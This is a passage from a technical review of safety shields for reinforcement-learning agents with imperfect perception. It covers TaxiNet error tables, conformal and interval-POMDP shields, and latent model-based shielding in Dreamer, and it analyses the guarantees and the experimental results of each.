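The abstract claims shields for environments two orders of magnitude larger than before, but the listed sizes show about a fivefold increase, from 10,368 states to 49,235. A 16×16 version of *Evade* is probably larger still, but the paper gives no state count for it.

In the learning experiments, agents with sub-shields had no violations either. During training they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for unshielded agents. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95%. The violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the 2022 paper. That paper averaged over six environments and this one has four, so the counts probably don't come from a new experiment.

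## A taxiing aircraft with neural perception and known dynamics

A belief-support shield is of little use to an agent that estimates its state from camera images with a neural network. The network occasionally confuses almost any two states, so the support soon contains states that need opposite actions, and the shield blocks everything. Two newer shields instead measure how often the network is wrong. Both assume known dynamics, and their main test case is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway.

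### Estimating a position from a picture

Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses images from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance from the centre line, in metres) and heading error (its angle to the centre line, in degrees). A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use two safety limits from their industrial partner, which require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

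They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions, sorted positions and headings into a few classes, and counted how often the network confused them. The counts for the heading were:

| True heading | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67% |
| 1 (turned to one side) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 96% |
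| 2 (turned to the other side) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 52% |

When the aircraft has heading 2, the network outputs "straight" for 38% of images. A classical shield that relies on this reading may permit another turn to the same side, which can take the aircraft past the limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the table before deployment to calculate how likely the whole system is to fail, whereas a shield must handle the same errors during the run, one image at a time.

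### A threshold on every action

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) first compute a shield for an agent that always knows its state, then adapt it to an agent whose perception network makes mistakes.

Their model has five classes of position and three of heading, so there are 15 safe states. At each step the aircraft rolls forward and goes straight, left or right. The chosen action takes effect with probability 0.9, and each of the other two happens instead with probability 0.05. Let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the lowest probability, over all later policies, that the aircraft is in an unsafe state right after action $a$ or enters one within $n$ further steps. The first-stage shield permits

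$$\Delta(s)=\{\,a : \sigma(s,a)\le\lambda\,\}.$$

A threshold of this kind doesn't keep the failure probability of a whole run below $\lambda$, as the robot that kept crossing the slick cell showed. Scarbro and colleagues prove what it does achieve. Suppose the starting state has a permitted action and no policy that obeys the shield can reach a safe state without one. Then, for every such policy,

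$$\Pr(\text{reach an unsafe state within } n' \text{ steps})\le 1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}.$$

The proof takes one step at a time. Since $\sigma(s,a)$ includes failures right after the action, a permitted action leads immediately to an unsafe state with probability at most $\lambda$. Otherwise the aircraft is in a safe state, which by assumption also has a permitted action, so the same argument applies to the next step. The aircraft therefore survives $n'$ steps with probability at least $(1-\lambda)^{n'}$. The lookahead $n$ doesn't appear in the bound because the proof uses only its first step. No better bound holds in general, because an agent that can stand still safely but keeps choosing an action that fails with probability $\lambda$ survives $n'$ steps with probability exactly $(1-\lambda)^{n'}$.

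With $\lambda=0.01$ and a run of 30 steps, the bound is $1-0.99^{30}\approx 0.26$. Keeping it below 1% would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0003. The bound is compatible with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because it rises towards 1 as the run gets longer, whereas they require one fixed bound on the whole run.

In the taxiing model, even $\lambda = 0.01$ is too strict to use. Whenever the nose points to one side, every action has at least a 5% chance of turning the aircraft further that way and past the limit, so a shield with $\lambda$ below 0.05 would permit no action there. Scarbro and colleagues used values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in their experiments. Even at 0.1, the bound for 30 steps is 0.96.

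### Stuck states

A stuck state is a safe state in which the shield permits no action. Pranger and Könighofer's tool avoids stuck states by falling back on the least risky action, but then the bound above no longer holds, because that action may still be very dangerous.

A shield that looks ahead can still let the agent reach a stuck state, where the shield blocks every action. Suppose the risk threshold is $\lambda=0.1$, and an action leads with probability 0.99 to a state where the agent fails with probability 0.1005 whatever it does, and otherwise to a harmless state. The action's risk is $0.99\cdot 0.1005\approx 0.0995$, so the shield permits it. In the likely next state, every action has a risk of 0.1005, so the shield blocks them all. Scarbro and colleagues construct a similar example in which a permitted action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The probability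 of getting stuck therefore has no general bound below 1, and their theorem has to assume that it is zero.

How bad a stuck state is depends on the machine. A taxiing aircraft can brake, take another picture or call a pilot. A designer can also treat stuck states as an early warning and estimate before deployment how often they will occur. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a stuck state may be no better than a failure.

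### A shield that acts on sets of states

The second stage uses conformal prediction to turn the network's single estimate into a set. For each image in a held-out calibration set, the score is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true state. The threshold $\hat q$ follows from these scores as before, and the prediction set $\hat S$ for a new image contains every state to which the network gives a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If the new image and its true state are exchangeable with the calibration data, $\hat S$ contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The conformal shield permits only the actions that are safe enough in all of these states:

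$$\hat\Delta(\hat S)=\bigcap_{s\in\hat S}\Delta(s).$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.3$ and the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway. If its nose points left, the shield permits only a right turn, because going straight leads off the taxiway. If its nose points right, another right turn would take it past the heading limit, so the shield permits only going straight or turning left. When the network can't distinguish the two headings, the set contains both states, no action is permitted in both, and the aircraft is stuck.

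The belief-support shield also requires an action to be safe in every state of a set, but it builds that set from the whole history, while the conformal shield uses only the latest image. The conformal shield does not use earlier images even if they showed the aircraft's heading clearly.

When $\hat S$ contains the true state, every permitted action has $\sigma(s,a)\le\lambda$. A permitted action therefore meets the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Scarbro and colleagues call this guarantee local because it concerns a single action. It also assumes that the best policy takes over after this action and sees the true state. They leave a bound for whole runs under imperfect perception to future work. Such a bound is hard to get because, with $\alpha=0.05$ and 30 independent images, at least one prediction set misses the true state with probability 79%.

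The coverage is also an average over all images, including those for which the shield permits no action. If the shield permits no action for 80% of images and all the misses fall among the other 20%, an overall miss rate of 5% becomes 25% among the images on which the aircraft acts. Some concentration of misses among those images is plausible, because large sets are more likely both to contain the true state and to leave the shield with no action to permit.

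Scarbro and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot, instead of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images, held back 15% for calibration and another 15% for testing, and tried coverages of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. A model checker then calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. Their baseline was the first-stage shield with the network's single best estimate.

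The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure. At 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and finished more often than with the baseline. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so much that it finished less often than with the baseline. Getting stuck also explains part of the drop in failures at high coverage, because a run that stops early has less time to fail.

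### Calibration data from a different agent

Scarbro and colleagues collected their calibration images by placing the robot at random positions on the taxiway. A shielded robot starts on the centre line and moves only as the shield permits, so it visits the 15 states in different proportions than the calibration set. Its images are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration data, and the local guarantee doesn't apply.

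TaxiNet's heading table shows that a change of policy alone can lower perception accuracy. The network reads the heading correctly in 70% of the 11,108 images. If a new policy kept the aircraft straight half the time and at heading 2 the other half, accuracy would fall to 60%, even with the same camera, network and weather. A conformal threshold computed from the original images would then be too low for the new mixture, and its coverage would fall too.

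Scarbro and colleagues suggest calibrating, collecting new images with the shielded robot, and repeating both steps. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. Each new threshold changes the shield and therefore the states the robot visits, so the images used to set a threshold may not represent the states the robot visits under it.

The same problem appears elsewhere in control. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a controller that shares its environment with other agents. A conformal safety margin changes how the controller behaves, the other agents react, and the data used to set the margin no longer apply. The paper calls this endogenous distribution shift. A threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, so *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset for the change of policy, which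 requires an assumed bound on the effect of that change. Other methods reweight the calibration data to match the new distribution, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces, and camera images are an extreme case.

### Separate error rates for each true state

Interval POMDP shielding, which Scarbro and Mangal proposed in 2026, avoids the problem by estimating a separate error rate for each true state. In the example above, the rows of the table stayed the same when the mixture of headings changed. At heading 2, the network still output "straight" for 38% of images. A shield that uses only the rows therefore doesn't depend on how often the agent visits each state.

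The rows come from a finite number of images, so the shield uses an interval for each entry. Let $n_s$ be the number of images with true state $s$, and $k$ the number of those that the network read as $o$. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability $Z(o\mid s)$ has the ends

$$Z^-(o\mid s)=B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha_{s,o}}{2};\,k,\,n_s-k+1\right),\qquad Z^+(o\mid s)=B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha_{s,o}}{2};\,k+1,\,n_s-k\right),$$

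where $B(q;a,b)$ is the $q$-quantile of a Beta distribution. If $k=0$ the lower end is 0, and if $k=n_s$ the upper end is 1. The lower end is the rate at which a count of $k$ or more would have a probability of only $\alpha_{s,o}/2$, and the upper end is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would. The interval misses the true rate with probability at most $\alpha_{s,o}$ for any number of images, whereas common approximations can miss more often when the sample is small or the rate is near 0 or 1.

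When the true heading was 1, TaxiNet reported "straight" in 91 of 2,101 images, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 5.3%. It never reported heading 2, but the interval for that mistake extends to 0.18%. A support-based shield that treated this mistake as impossible would permanently rule out heading 1 after a reading of 2. One rare mistake could then remove the true state from the support, as the forgotten wheel spin did in the corridor.

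The shield requires every interval to contain its true rate. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. If the $\alpha_{s,o}$ add up to $\delta$, then all the true rates lie in their intervals with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds even though the entries in one row depend on each other, but splitting $\delta$ among the entries makes the intervals wider. With 16 states and 16 possible readings there are 256 entries, so a total of 0.05 leaves only about 0.0002 for each. The experiments use a significance level of 0.05, and the theorem requires this to be the total over all entries. At 0.05 per entry, the sum would be 12.8, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

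### Moving a set of beliefs forward

With known error rates, Bayes' rule gives one belief after each reading. If only intervals for the rates are known, it gives a different belief for every table of rates that fits the intervals, and the shield has to allow for all of them. The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes unmanageable, because it can stop being convex after a single update and the number of its extreme points grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore track a simpler set that contains it, called the belief envelope. In their experiments, the envelope consists of a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state.

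One update has four parts:

1. The known dynamics turn a belief $b$ into a prediction $y$, where $y_{s'}=\sum_s \mathcal P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_s$. This is linear in $b$.
2. The reading $o$ weights each prediction by an unknown rate $w_s$ from its interval, which gives $u_s=y_s w_s$. This is a product of two unknowns, which a linear program can't handle. The McCormick relaxation replaces it with four linear inequalities.
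3. The new belief is $b'_s=u_s/\sum_j u_j$. The Charnes–Cooper transformation removes the division by rescaling all the variables so that the $u_j$ add up to one.
4. For each state, one linear program finds the smallest possible $b'_s$ and another finds the largest. These values form the next envelope.

If $y$ lies between $L$ and $U$ and $w$ lies between $w^-$ and $w^+$, the McCormick inequalities for $u=yw$ are

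$$\begin{aligned}u&\ge w^-y+Lw-Lw^-, & u&\ge w^+y+Uw-Uw^+,\\ u&\le w^-y+Uw-Uw^-, & u&\le w^+y+Lw-Lw^+.\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality follows from multiplying out $(y-L)(w-w^-)\ge 0$, and the others follow in the same way. Every true product satisfies all four, but so do some values that aren't products, so the relaxation can make the envelope too large but never too small. The Charnes–Cooper step is exact because it only rewrites the problem.

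To decide on an action, the shield finds the belief in the envelope $\hat{\mathcal B}$ that gives the lowest probability of being in a state where the perfect-perception shield permits the action. It admits the action if

$$\min_{b\in\hat{\mathcal B}}\ \sum_{s\,:\,a\in\Omega(s)} b_s\ \ge\ \beta,$$

where $\Omega(s)$ is the set of actions that the perfect-perception shield permits in $s$. Adding up probabilities and comparing the total with a threshold is the rule from the six-cell grid. There an error in the sensor model could inflate the total without any warning, and taking the minimum over the envelope protects against such errors as long as the true rates lie in their intervals.

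### An example with two states

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with a system that has states 1 and 2 and never moves between them. The current envelope puts the probability of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor has two possible readings, $o$ and $\bar o$, with these intervals:

| True state | Reading $o$ | Reading $\bar o$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

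The two probabilities in a row must add up to one, which narrows the intervals for $o$ to 0.7–0.9 in state 1 and 0.2–0.4 in state 2. The sensor now reads $o$. State 1 is least likely if its earlier probability was 0.4, its rate is 0.7 and the rate of state 2 is 0.4. It is most likely at the opposite extremes:

$$\frac{0.4\cdot0.7}{0.4\cdot0.7+0.6\cdot0.4}=\frac{7}{13}\approx0.538,\qquad \frac{0.6\cdot0.9}{0.6\cdot0.9+0.4\cdot0.2}=\frac{27}{31}\approx0.871.$$

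If an action is safe only in state 1, its score is 7/13, or about 0.54. The shield admits it at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would calculate a probability of 0.73 and admit the action at a threshold of 0.7, although the true probability could be as low as 0.54.

A support-based shield would block the action whatever threshold the designer chose, because both states are still possible. Each further reading of $o$ multiplies the lowest possible odds of state 1 by at least 7/4, so after five such readings in a row the lower bound on its probability is about 0.92. The interval shield would then admit the action at a threshold of 0.9, but the support-based shield would still block it because the support would still be $\{1,2\}$.

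### Two theorems about the interval shield

The first theorem is about a single decision. Assume that the true error rates lie within the intervals. If the shield admits action $a$ after the history $h_t$, then

$$\Pr(a\in\Omega(s_t)\mid h_t)\ge\beta$$

for every table of error rates that fits the intervals, including the true one. The probability here is over the hidden state $s_t$, given what the agent has done and read so far. The proof is short: the envelope contains the belief that each such table would produce, and the shield checks the worst belief in the envelope.

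The second theorem covers a run of $H$ steps. It needs a set $C$ of safe states such that, from any state in $C$, every action that the perfect-perception shield permits keeps the system in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$. If the agent certainly starts in $C$ and takes only admitted actions, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{D}\Big[\Pr(\text{the system stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps})\ge(\beta\gamma)^H\Big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

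The outer probability is over the labelled images $D$ from which the designer computes the intervals. With probability at most $\delta$, these images give at least one interval that misses its true rate. The inner probability is over what happens during a run, including the effects of actions and the network's readings. As in the conformal work, each step multiplies the bound by another factor.

In all four test models $\gamma=1$, so the whole allowance for failure comes from perception. With $\beta=0.95$ and 20 steps, the theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays safe with a probability of at least 36%. Guaranteeing 99% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.9995. The system can do much better than its guarantee. In 200 simulated TaxiNet runs at $\beta=0.95$, 66% avoided failure. On the grid task *Obstacle*, 94% did, against a guarantee of 28% over 25 steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that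 the shield will always allow at least one action.

### Results on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal tested the envelope shield and four alternatives. The memoryless shield calculates a belief from the latest reading alone. The single-belief shield applies Bayes' rule to the whole history with one estimated table of error rates. The sampling shield tracks up to 500 individual beliefs and tries 100 randomly chosen sets of error rates at each step. The fourth alternative is the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues.

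The tasks were TaxiNet, *Obstacle*, *Refuel* and CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Scarbro and Mangal changed the sensors in *Obstacle* and *Refuel*, so the results don't compare directly with those of Carr and colleagues. In *Refuel*, for example, the agent can no longer read directly whether it has any fuel left. The same kind of trained controller proposed the actions each time, and a random admitted action replaced any that the shield rejected. For each shield, the table gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, at the threshold with the fewest failures:

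| Task | States / readings | Memoryless | Single belief | Sampling | Envelope | Support-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 / 16 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 9 / 91 |
| *Obstacle* | 50 / 3 | 1 / 99 | 16 / 52.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 1 / 99 |
| CartPole | 82 / 82 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | too slow | 1.5 / 0 |
| *Refuel* | 344 / 29 | 0 / 97.5 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 100 | too slow | too many supports |

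On TaxiNet, the support-based shield found no winning support, so its theorem did not apply and nearly every run ended immediately. The envelope shield let 53% of runs finish safely but failed in a quarter of all runs, which is far too often for an aircraft. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this mainly to the noisy readings. A single reading leaves several states plausible, and a shield can't recover information that the camera did not supply. On CartPole, where each reading nearly identifies the state, the simplest shield did as well as the others.

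The envelope's advantage over a single belief is less certain than it appears from the table. In these runs, the envelope cut failures on TaxiNet by 10 percentage points. In a separate test, Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the intervals and searched within them for the most harmful error rates. At a threshold of 0.9, the best envelope setting failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the best single-belief setting failed in 29.5% and got stuck in only 0.5%. A designer who can accept 2.5 percentage points more failures would choose the single belief, which also takes far less computation.

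The ranking of the shields also changes if the aim is to finish safely as often as possible. With thresholds chosen for that purpose, 63% of TaxiNet runs finished under the single-belief shield and 53% under the envelope. In *Refuel*, 97% of runs finished and 3% failed under the memoryless shield, while 62% finished and 0.5% failed under the single-belief shield.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal shield, using the network and images from the Turtlebot4 simulation. At 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95% coverage, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, while the single-belief shield failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%. All of these results are poor, but the two interval-POMDP shields finished 22% and 38% of runs, respectively, with failure rates well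 below 75%. The comparison assumed no distribution shift, so it shows the value of using the history and the probabilities but doesn't test the main argument for per-state error rates.

Computing the envelope requires solving two linear programs per state at every step, in addition to those that bound the predictions. On TaxiNet, a decision with the envelope took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 for the sampling shield and about 0.01 for the single belief. The envelope was too slow to use on CartPole, which has 82 states, and *Refuel*, which has 344. The sampling shield handled both, taking 384 milliseconds per decision in *Refuel*.

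However, sampling does not guarantee a lower bound on the worst-case score. The envelope contains every possible belief and perhaps some impossible ones, so its minimum score is never above the true worst case. The sampled beliefs are all possible but may not include the worst one, so the shield can allow an action that the envelope would block. On TaxiNet, the envelope's score for an action was on average about 5 percentage points below the lowest score among the sampled beliefs. The exact worst case lies between the two.

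### Changes after the data collection

The two shields tolerate different changes between data collection and deployment:

| Change | Conformal shield | Interval shield |
|---|---|---|
| The agent visits the states in different proportions | needs new calibration data | guarantee still holds |
| New light, weather or camera changes the error rates | needs new calibration data | guarantee holds only while the rates stay within the intervals |
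| The aircraft responds differently to its controls | needs a new model | needs a new model |

A conformal shield could also remain valid under the first change if the designer calibrated a separate threshold for each true state. With about 825 calibration images and 15 states, each state would have around 55 images. That is enough for 95% coverage, but at 99% the threshold would be infinite and every prediction set would contain all the states.

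The interval shield's tolerance for new policies depends on how finely the designer divides the states into classes. All positions in a class count as the same state, but the network may err more often near the edge of a class than in the middle. If so, a policy that keeps the aircraft near an edge changes the error rate for the class, even in the same weather.

Errors that persist from one picture to the next are another risk. The POMDP treats each reading as an independent draw that depends only on the current state. Under that assumption, TaxiNet would report "straight" for an aircraft at heading 2 three times in a row with probability $0.377^3$, about 5%. But if the error comes from a tar seam that looks like the centre line, the network will probably make the same error in all three pictures, and the probability is closer to 38%. The belief update would then treat one mistake as three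 independent pieces of evidence, and the shield could allow a turn in the wrong direction even though every entry in the error table is correct.

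## Shielding by imagined rollouts in a learned world model

The shields for the taxiing aircraft rely on a list of states and on known dynamics. An agent that learns from a game screen or a robot's camera may have neither, so its shield has to learn both. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which predicts an action's consequences using imagined rollouts in a latent world model. The designer only has to label the state at every real time step as safe or unsafe.

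### Latent shielding

He and colleagues started from Dreamer and added a head that predicts the safety label from the latent. The head trains together with the rest of the world model. Before each action, the shield works as follows:

1. Starting from the current latent, the model imagines several futures. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the agent's own policy, plus a little random noise to make the futures more varied.
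2. The safety head labels every imagined latent. A future counts as a violation if the head labels any of its latents unsafe.
3. If the share of violations exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds a safe future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

Checking a sample of futures takes little compute, but the result is noisy. With 20 futures and a threshold of 0.15, both typical of their settings, the shield rejects an action only if at least four futures contain a violation. An action with a 20% chance of a violation would pass 41% of the time, even if the world model were perfect.

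The shield can also interfere with its own training. If an untrained safety head labels everything unsafe, the agent may never collect the experience that would correct it. He et al. therefore introduce the shield gradually. In their grid task, they left it off for the first ten episodes, then turned it on in every third and later every second episode, and kept it on permanently after thirty. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule collected more reward than agents with a shield from the start.

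In the grid task, the agent receives a 64×64 image and has to reach targets without stepping on red squares. In the second task, a car has to get as close as possible to a cliff edge, and its controls sometimes stick. Here the agent reads its distance and speed directly. The comparisons were Dreamer without a shield, a shield that searches ahead in the environment's own simulator, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which has no world model and limits the average number of violations. Each cell gives the violations per test episode, followed by the total during training, averaged over five agents:

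| Task | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator shield | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 0.30 / 1,262 | 2.25 / 2,306 | 0 / 0 | 13.43 / 16,455 |
| Grid, generated layouts | 4.50 / 14,018 | 33.7 / 15,309 | 0 / 0 | 19.60 / 18,705 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 / 58 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 24 | 3.40 / 973 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.18 / 92 | 0.54 / 158 | 0.22 / 80 | 0.48 / 3,126 |

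After training, the latent shield cut violations in both grid tasks to about an eighth of the number without it. But during training, the shielded agent still entered red squares 1,262 times on the fixed layout and 14,018 times on generated layouts. On the generated layouts, the difference from the unshielded agents was well within the spread between runs.

These violations are part of the method, because the safety head can only learn to recognize unsafe states from examples. He et al. call them a necessary sacrifice unless pre-training is possible. The agent with the simulator shield never entered a red square, and the decoded frames from its model's imagined rollouts were less accurate than the latent-shielded agent's. He et al. suggest that its model represented unsafe states poorly because the agent had never entered one.

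### Looking past the end of a rollout

The length of the imagined futures limits what a shield can prevent. He and colleagues used futures of two steps in the grid and six at the cliff. Suppose the ice in the six-cell grid were twenty cells long, and a robot that stepped onto it slid one cell per step. The robot would fall into the pit on step 21. If the shield imagines 15 steps, every future ends with the robot unharmed on the ice, so the shield permits the first step. The pit comes within range six steps later, when every action already leads to it.

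Model errors accumulate over longer rollouts, so Goodall and Belardinelli keep the rollouts at 15 steps and add a safety critic. This network estimates the future cost from a given latent if the agent follows its task policy, which is trained for reward. A violation has a cost of $C=10$, and the critic discounts a cost $t$ steps ahead by a factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$, with $\gamma=0.997$.

The critic trains on rollouts that start from stored observations. The last cell of ice is one step from the pit, so the critic learns a value near 10 for it. The value falls slightly with each cell farther back, but even the first cell ends up with a value of about 9.4, although no rollout covered the whole patch.

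Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) had already used such critics in a shield built on DreamerV2, described in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*. They also replaced the search for another action with a backup policy trained only to minimise cost, and dropped the gradual introduction of the shield.

### One decision, step by step

Approximate model-based shielding puts these parts together. The designer chooses $\Delta$, the tolerated probability of a violation within the next $T$ steps, and a margin $\varepsilon$ for errors in estimating it. At each time step:

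1. The encoder turns the new image into a latent, and the task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model imagines $m$ futures of $H$ steps. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the task policy.
3. For each future, the shield adds up the discounted predicted costs and the critic's estimate at the last latent. There are two critics, and the shield uses the lower estimate to avoid being too conservative.
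4. Future $i$ counts as safe, written $X_i=1$, if its total is below $\gamma^{T-1}C$, the discounted cost of a violation at step $T$. Otherwise $X_i=0$.
5. The shield permits the action if

$$\tilde\mu=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m X_i\ \ge\ 1-\Delta+\varepsilon,$$

and otherwise the backup policy chooses an action.

The Atari experiments use $\Delta=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.09$, $m=512$, $H=15$ and $T=30$. The shield therefore permits an action only if at most 5 of the 512 futures count as unsafe.

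The probabilistic shields for a known MDP calculated an action's risk as if the safest policy took over afterwards. This shield assumes that the task policy stays in control, which is closer to what the agent will do. But it never simulates the backup policy, another learned network that takes over when the shield rejects an action, and nothing in the algorithm checks that this network can still prevent the accident.

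The critic averages over possible outcomes, so the limit $\gamma^{T-1}C$ only works if what happens after the rollout is nearly certain. Suppose the far end of the long ice patch forks, so that the robot slides into the pit with probability 0.5 and onto firm ground otherwise. An accurate critic gives the last imagined latent a value of about 5. The limit is about 9.2, so all 512 futures count as safe, and the shield permits an action with a 50% chance of failure within 30 steps. If the fork and the pit were within the first 15 steps, about half the futures would end in the pit and the shield would reject the action. Averaging the total costs of the futures and dividing by $C$ would avoid the problem.

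### How many rollouts the bound requires

Let $\mu$ be the true probability that the agent stays safe for the next $n$ steps if it follows the task policy. The estimate $\tilde\mu$ can be wrong because the shield samples only $m$ futures, and because the model that produces them is inaccurate. Goodall and Belardinelli allow each source to contribute an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$.

Hoeffding's inequality handles the sampling error. The average of $m$ independent yes-or-no outcomes misses its expected value by $\varepsilon/2$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen error probability $\delta$ gives

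$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is $246.9\times5.298$, or 1,309 rollouts. The experiments used 512, which Goodall and Belardinelli say is enough under a similar bound that only limits how far the shield overestimates safety. But the usual one-sided version of the formula, with $1/\delta$ in place of $2/\delta$, still requires 1,138. A stricter safety level, with $\Delta$ lowered to 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.009, would require 130,823 rollouts before every action.

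More rollouts don't reduce the model error. For that, the theorem limits the total variation distance between the true distribution of the next state, $\mathcal T(\cdot\mid s)$, and the learned one, $\widehat{\mathcal T}(\cdot\mid s)$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The condition is

$$D_{TV}\big(\mathcal T(\cdot\mid s),\widehat{\mathcal T}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\alpha\le\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

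Such a condition helps because, if the real system and the model start from the same state, we can pair their random outcomes so that they differ at each step with probability at most $\alpha$. The two then separate within $n$ steps with probability at most $n\alpha$, so their probabilities of staying safe over those steps differ by at most $n\alpha$.

This argument shows that $\alpha$ has to be at most $\varepsilon/(2n)$ to keep the model error within $\varepsilon/2$. The published proof allows an $\alpha$ twice as large because it uses an incorrect bound of $n\alpha/2$ on the model error. For example, if a model predicts that nothing ever fails, while the real system fails with probability 0.003 at every step, then $\alpha=0.003$. Over 30 steps the real system fails with probability 8.6%, so the model error is 8.6%, but the published bound is 4.5%. Halving the permitted $\alpha$ repairs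 the proof.

At the Atari settings, the corrected condition is $\alpha\le0.0015$. Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how much data would establish such a condition in a small MDP where the learner counts transitions. For a grid with four actions and four possible next states, their formula gives about 57 million trials of each action in a given state, at $\delta=0.01$. The formula is probably loose, but the Atari agents trained on only 10 million interactions in total.

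If both conditions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, so a permitted action has $\mu\ge1-\Delta$. With $\Delta=0.1$, the shield allows a 10% chance of a violation in the next 30 steps, about two seconds of an Atari game. This bound applies to a single decision, so, as with the other shields that put a threshold on each action, the probability of a violation over a whole run can be far higher.

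The margin can go in either direction. In their earlier paper, Goodall and Belardinelli chose the stricter rule but point out that a shield could instead require $\tilde\mu\ge1-\Delta-\varepsilon$. It would then rarely block an action that meets the safety level, but it would let through some that don't.

### Assumptions that the experiments do not check

The theorem above is about a system whose state the agent observes. To apply it to images, Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the latent $b_t$ carries everything that past observations and actions reveal about the state:

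$$p(s_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{\le t})=p(s_t\mid b_t).$$

Under this assumption, they prove that the error in predicting the next state is no larger than the error in predicting the next latent:

$$D\big(\mathcal T(s'\mid b),\widehat{\mathcal T}(s'\mid b)\big)\le D\big(\mathcal T(b'\mid b),\widehat{\mathcal T}(b'\mid b)\big),$$

where $D$ can be the total variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or another measure of the same family. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, by which no further processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Dreamer trains its latent dynamics to match the encoder's output, so Goodall and Belardinelli argue that training also pushes down the error in the state.

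This argument depends on the assumption about the latent. If an encoder mapped every image to the same latent, the next latent would be perfectly predictable and the right-hand side would be zero, but the latent would contain no information about where the robot is. Dreamer is unlikely to collapse this completely because its decoder has to reconstruct the image, but the latent can still lose some information. In the corridor, the robot can tell K from L only by remembering that it saw the end wall. If the recurrent state loses that memory, one latent represents both cells, and the model predicts the exit and the hole in the proportions found in its training data. If 99.5% of past moves down happened in K, almost all imagined futures end at the exit, and the shield will usually permit the move in L as well.

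The condition on the dynamics is just as hard to meet. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the bound to continuous states and actions. It requires a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ at every state, which is 0.0000045 nats with the Atari values. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, this implies the corrected condition $\varepsilon/(2n)$.

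Training in DreamerV3 stops reducing its own divergence once it falls below 1 nat, which is more than 200,000 times that limit. The two quantities differ because Dreamer compares its prediction with what the encoder infers after receiving the image, which can contain information that no model could predict. A training divergence of 1 nat therefore doesn't prove that the model is that inaccurate. But training gives no reason to expect the required accuracy either, especially not at every state, as the theorem requires. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough.

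The Atari experiments measure neither the accuracy of the dynamics nor whether the latent carries the state. Several other components also have to work:

| Component | What the argument needs | What the experiments use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost head | correct labels for imagined states | a network that learns from labels on real states |
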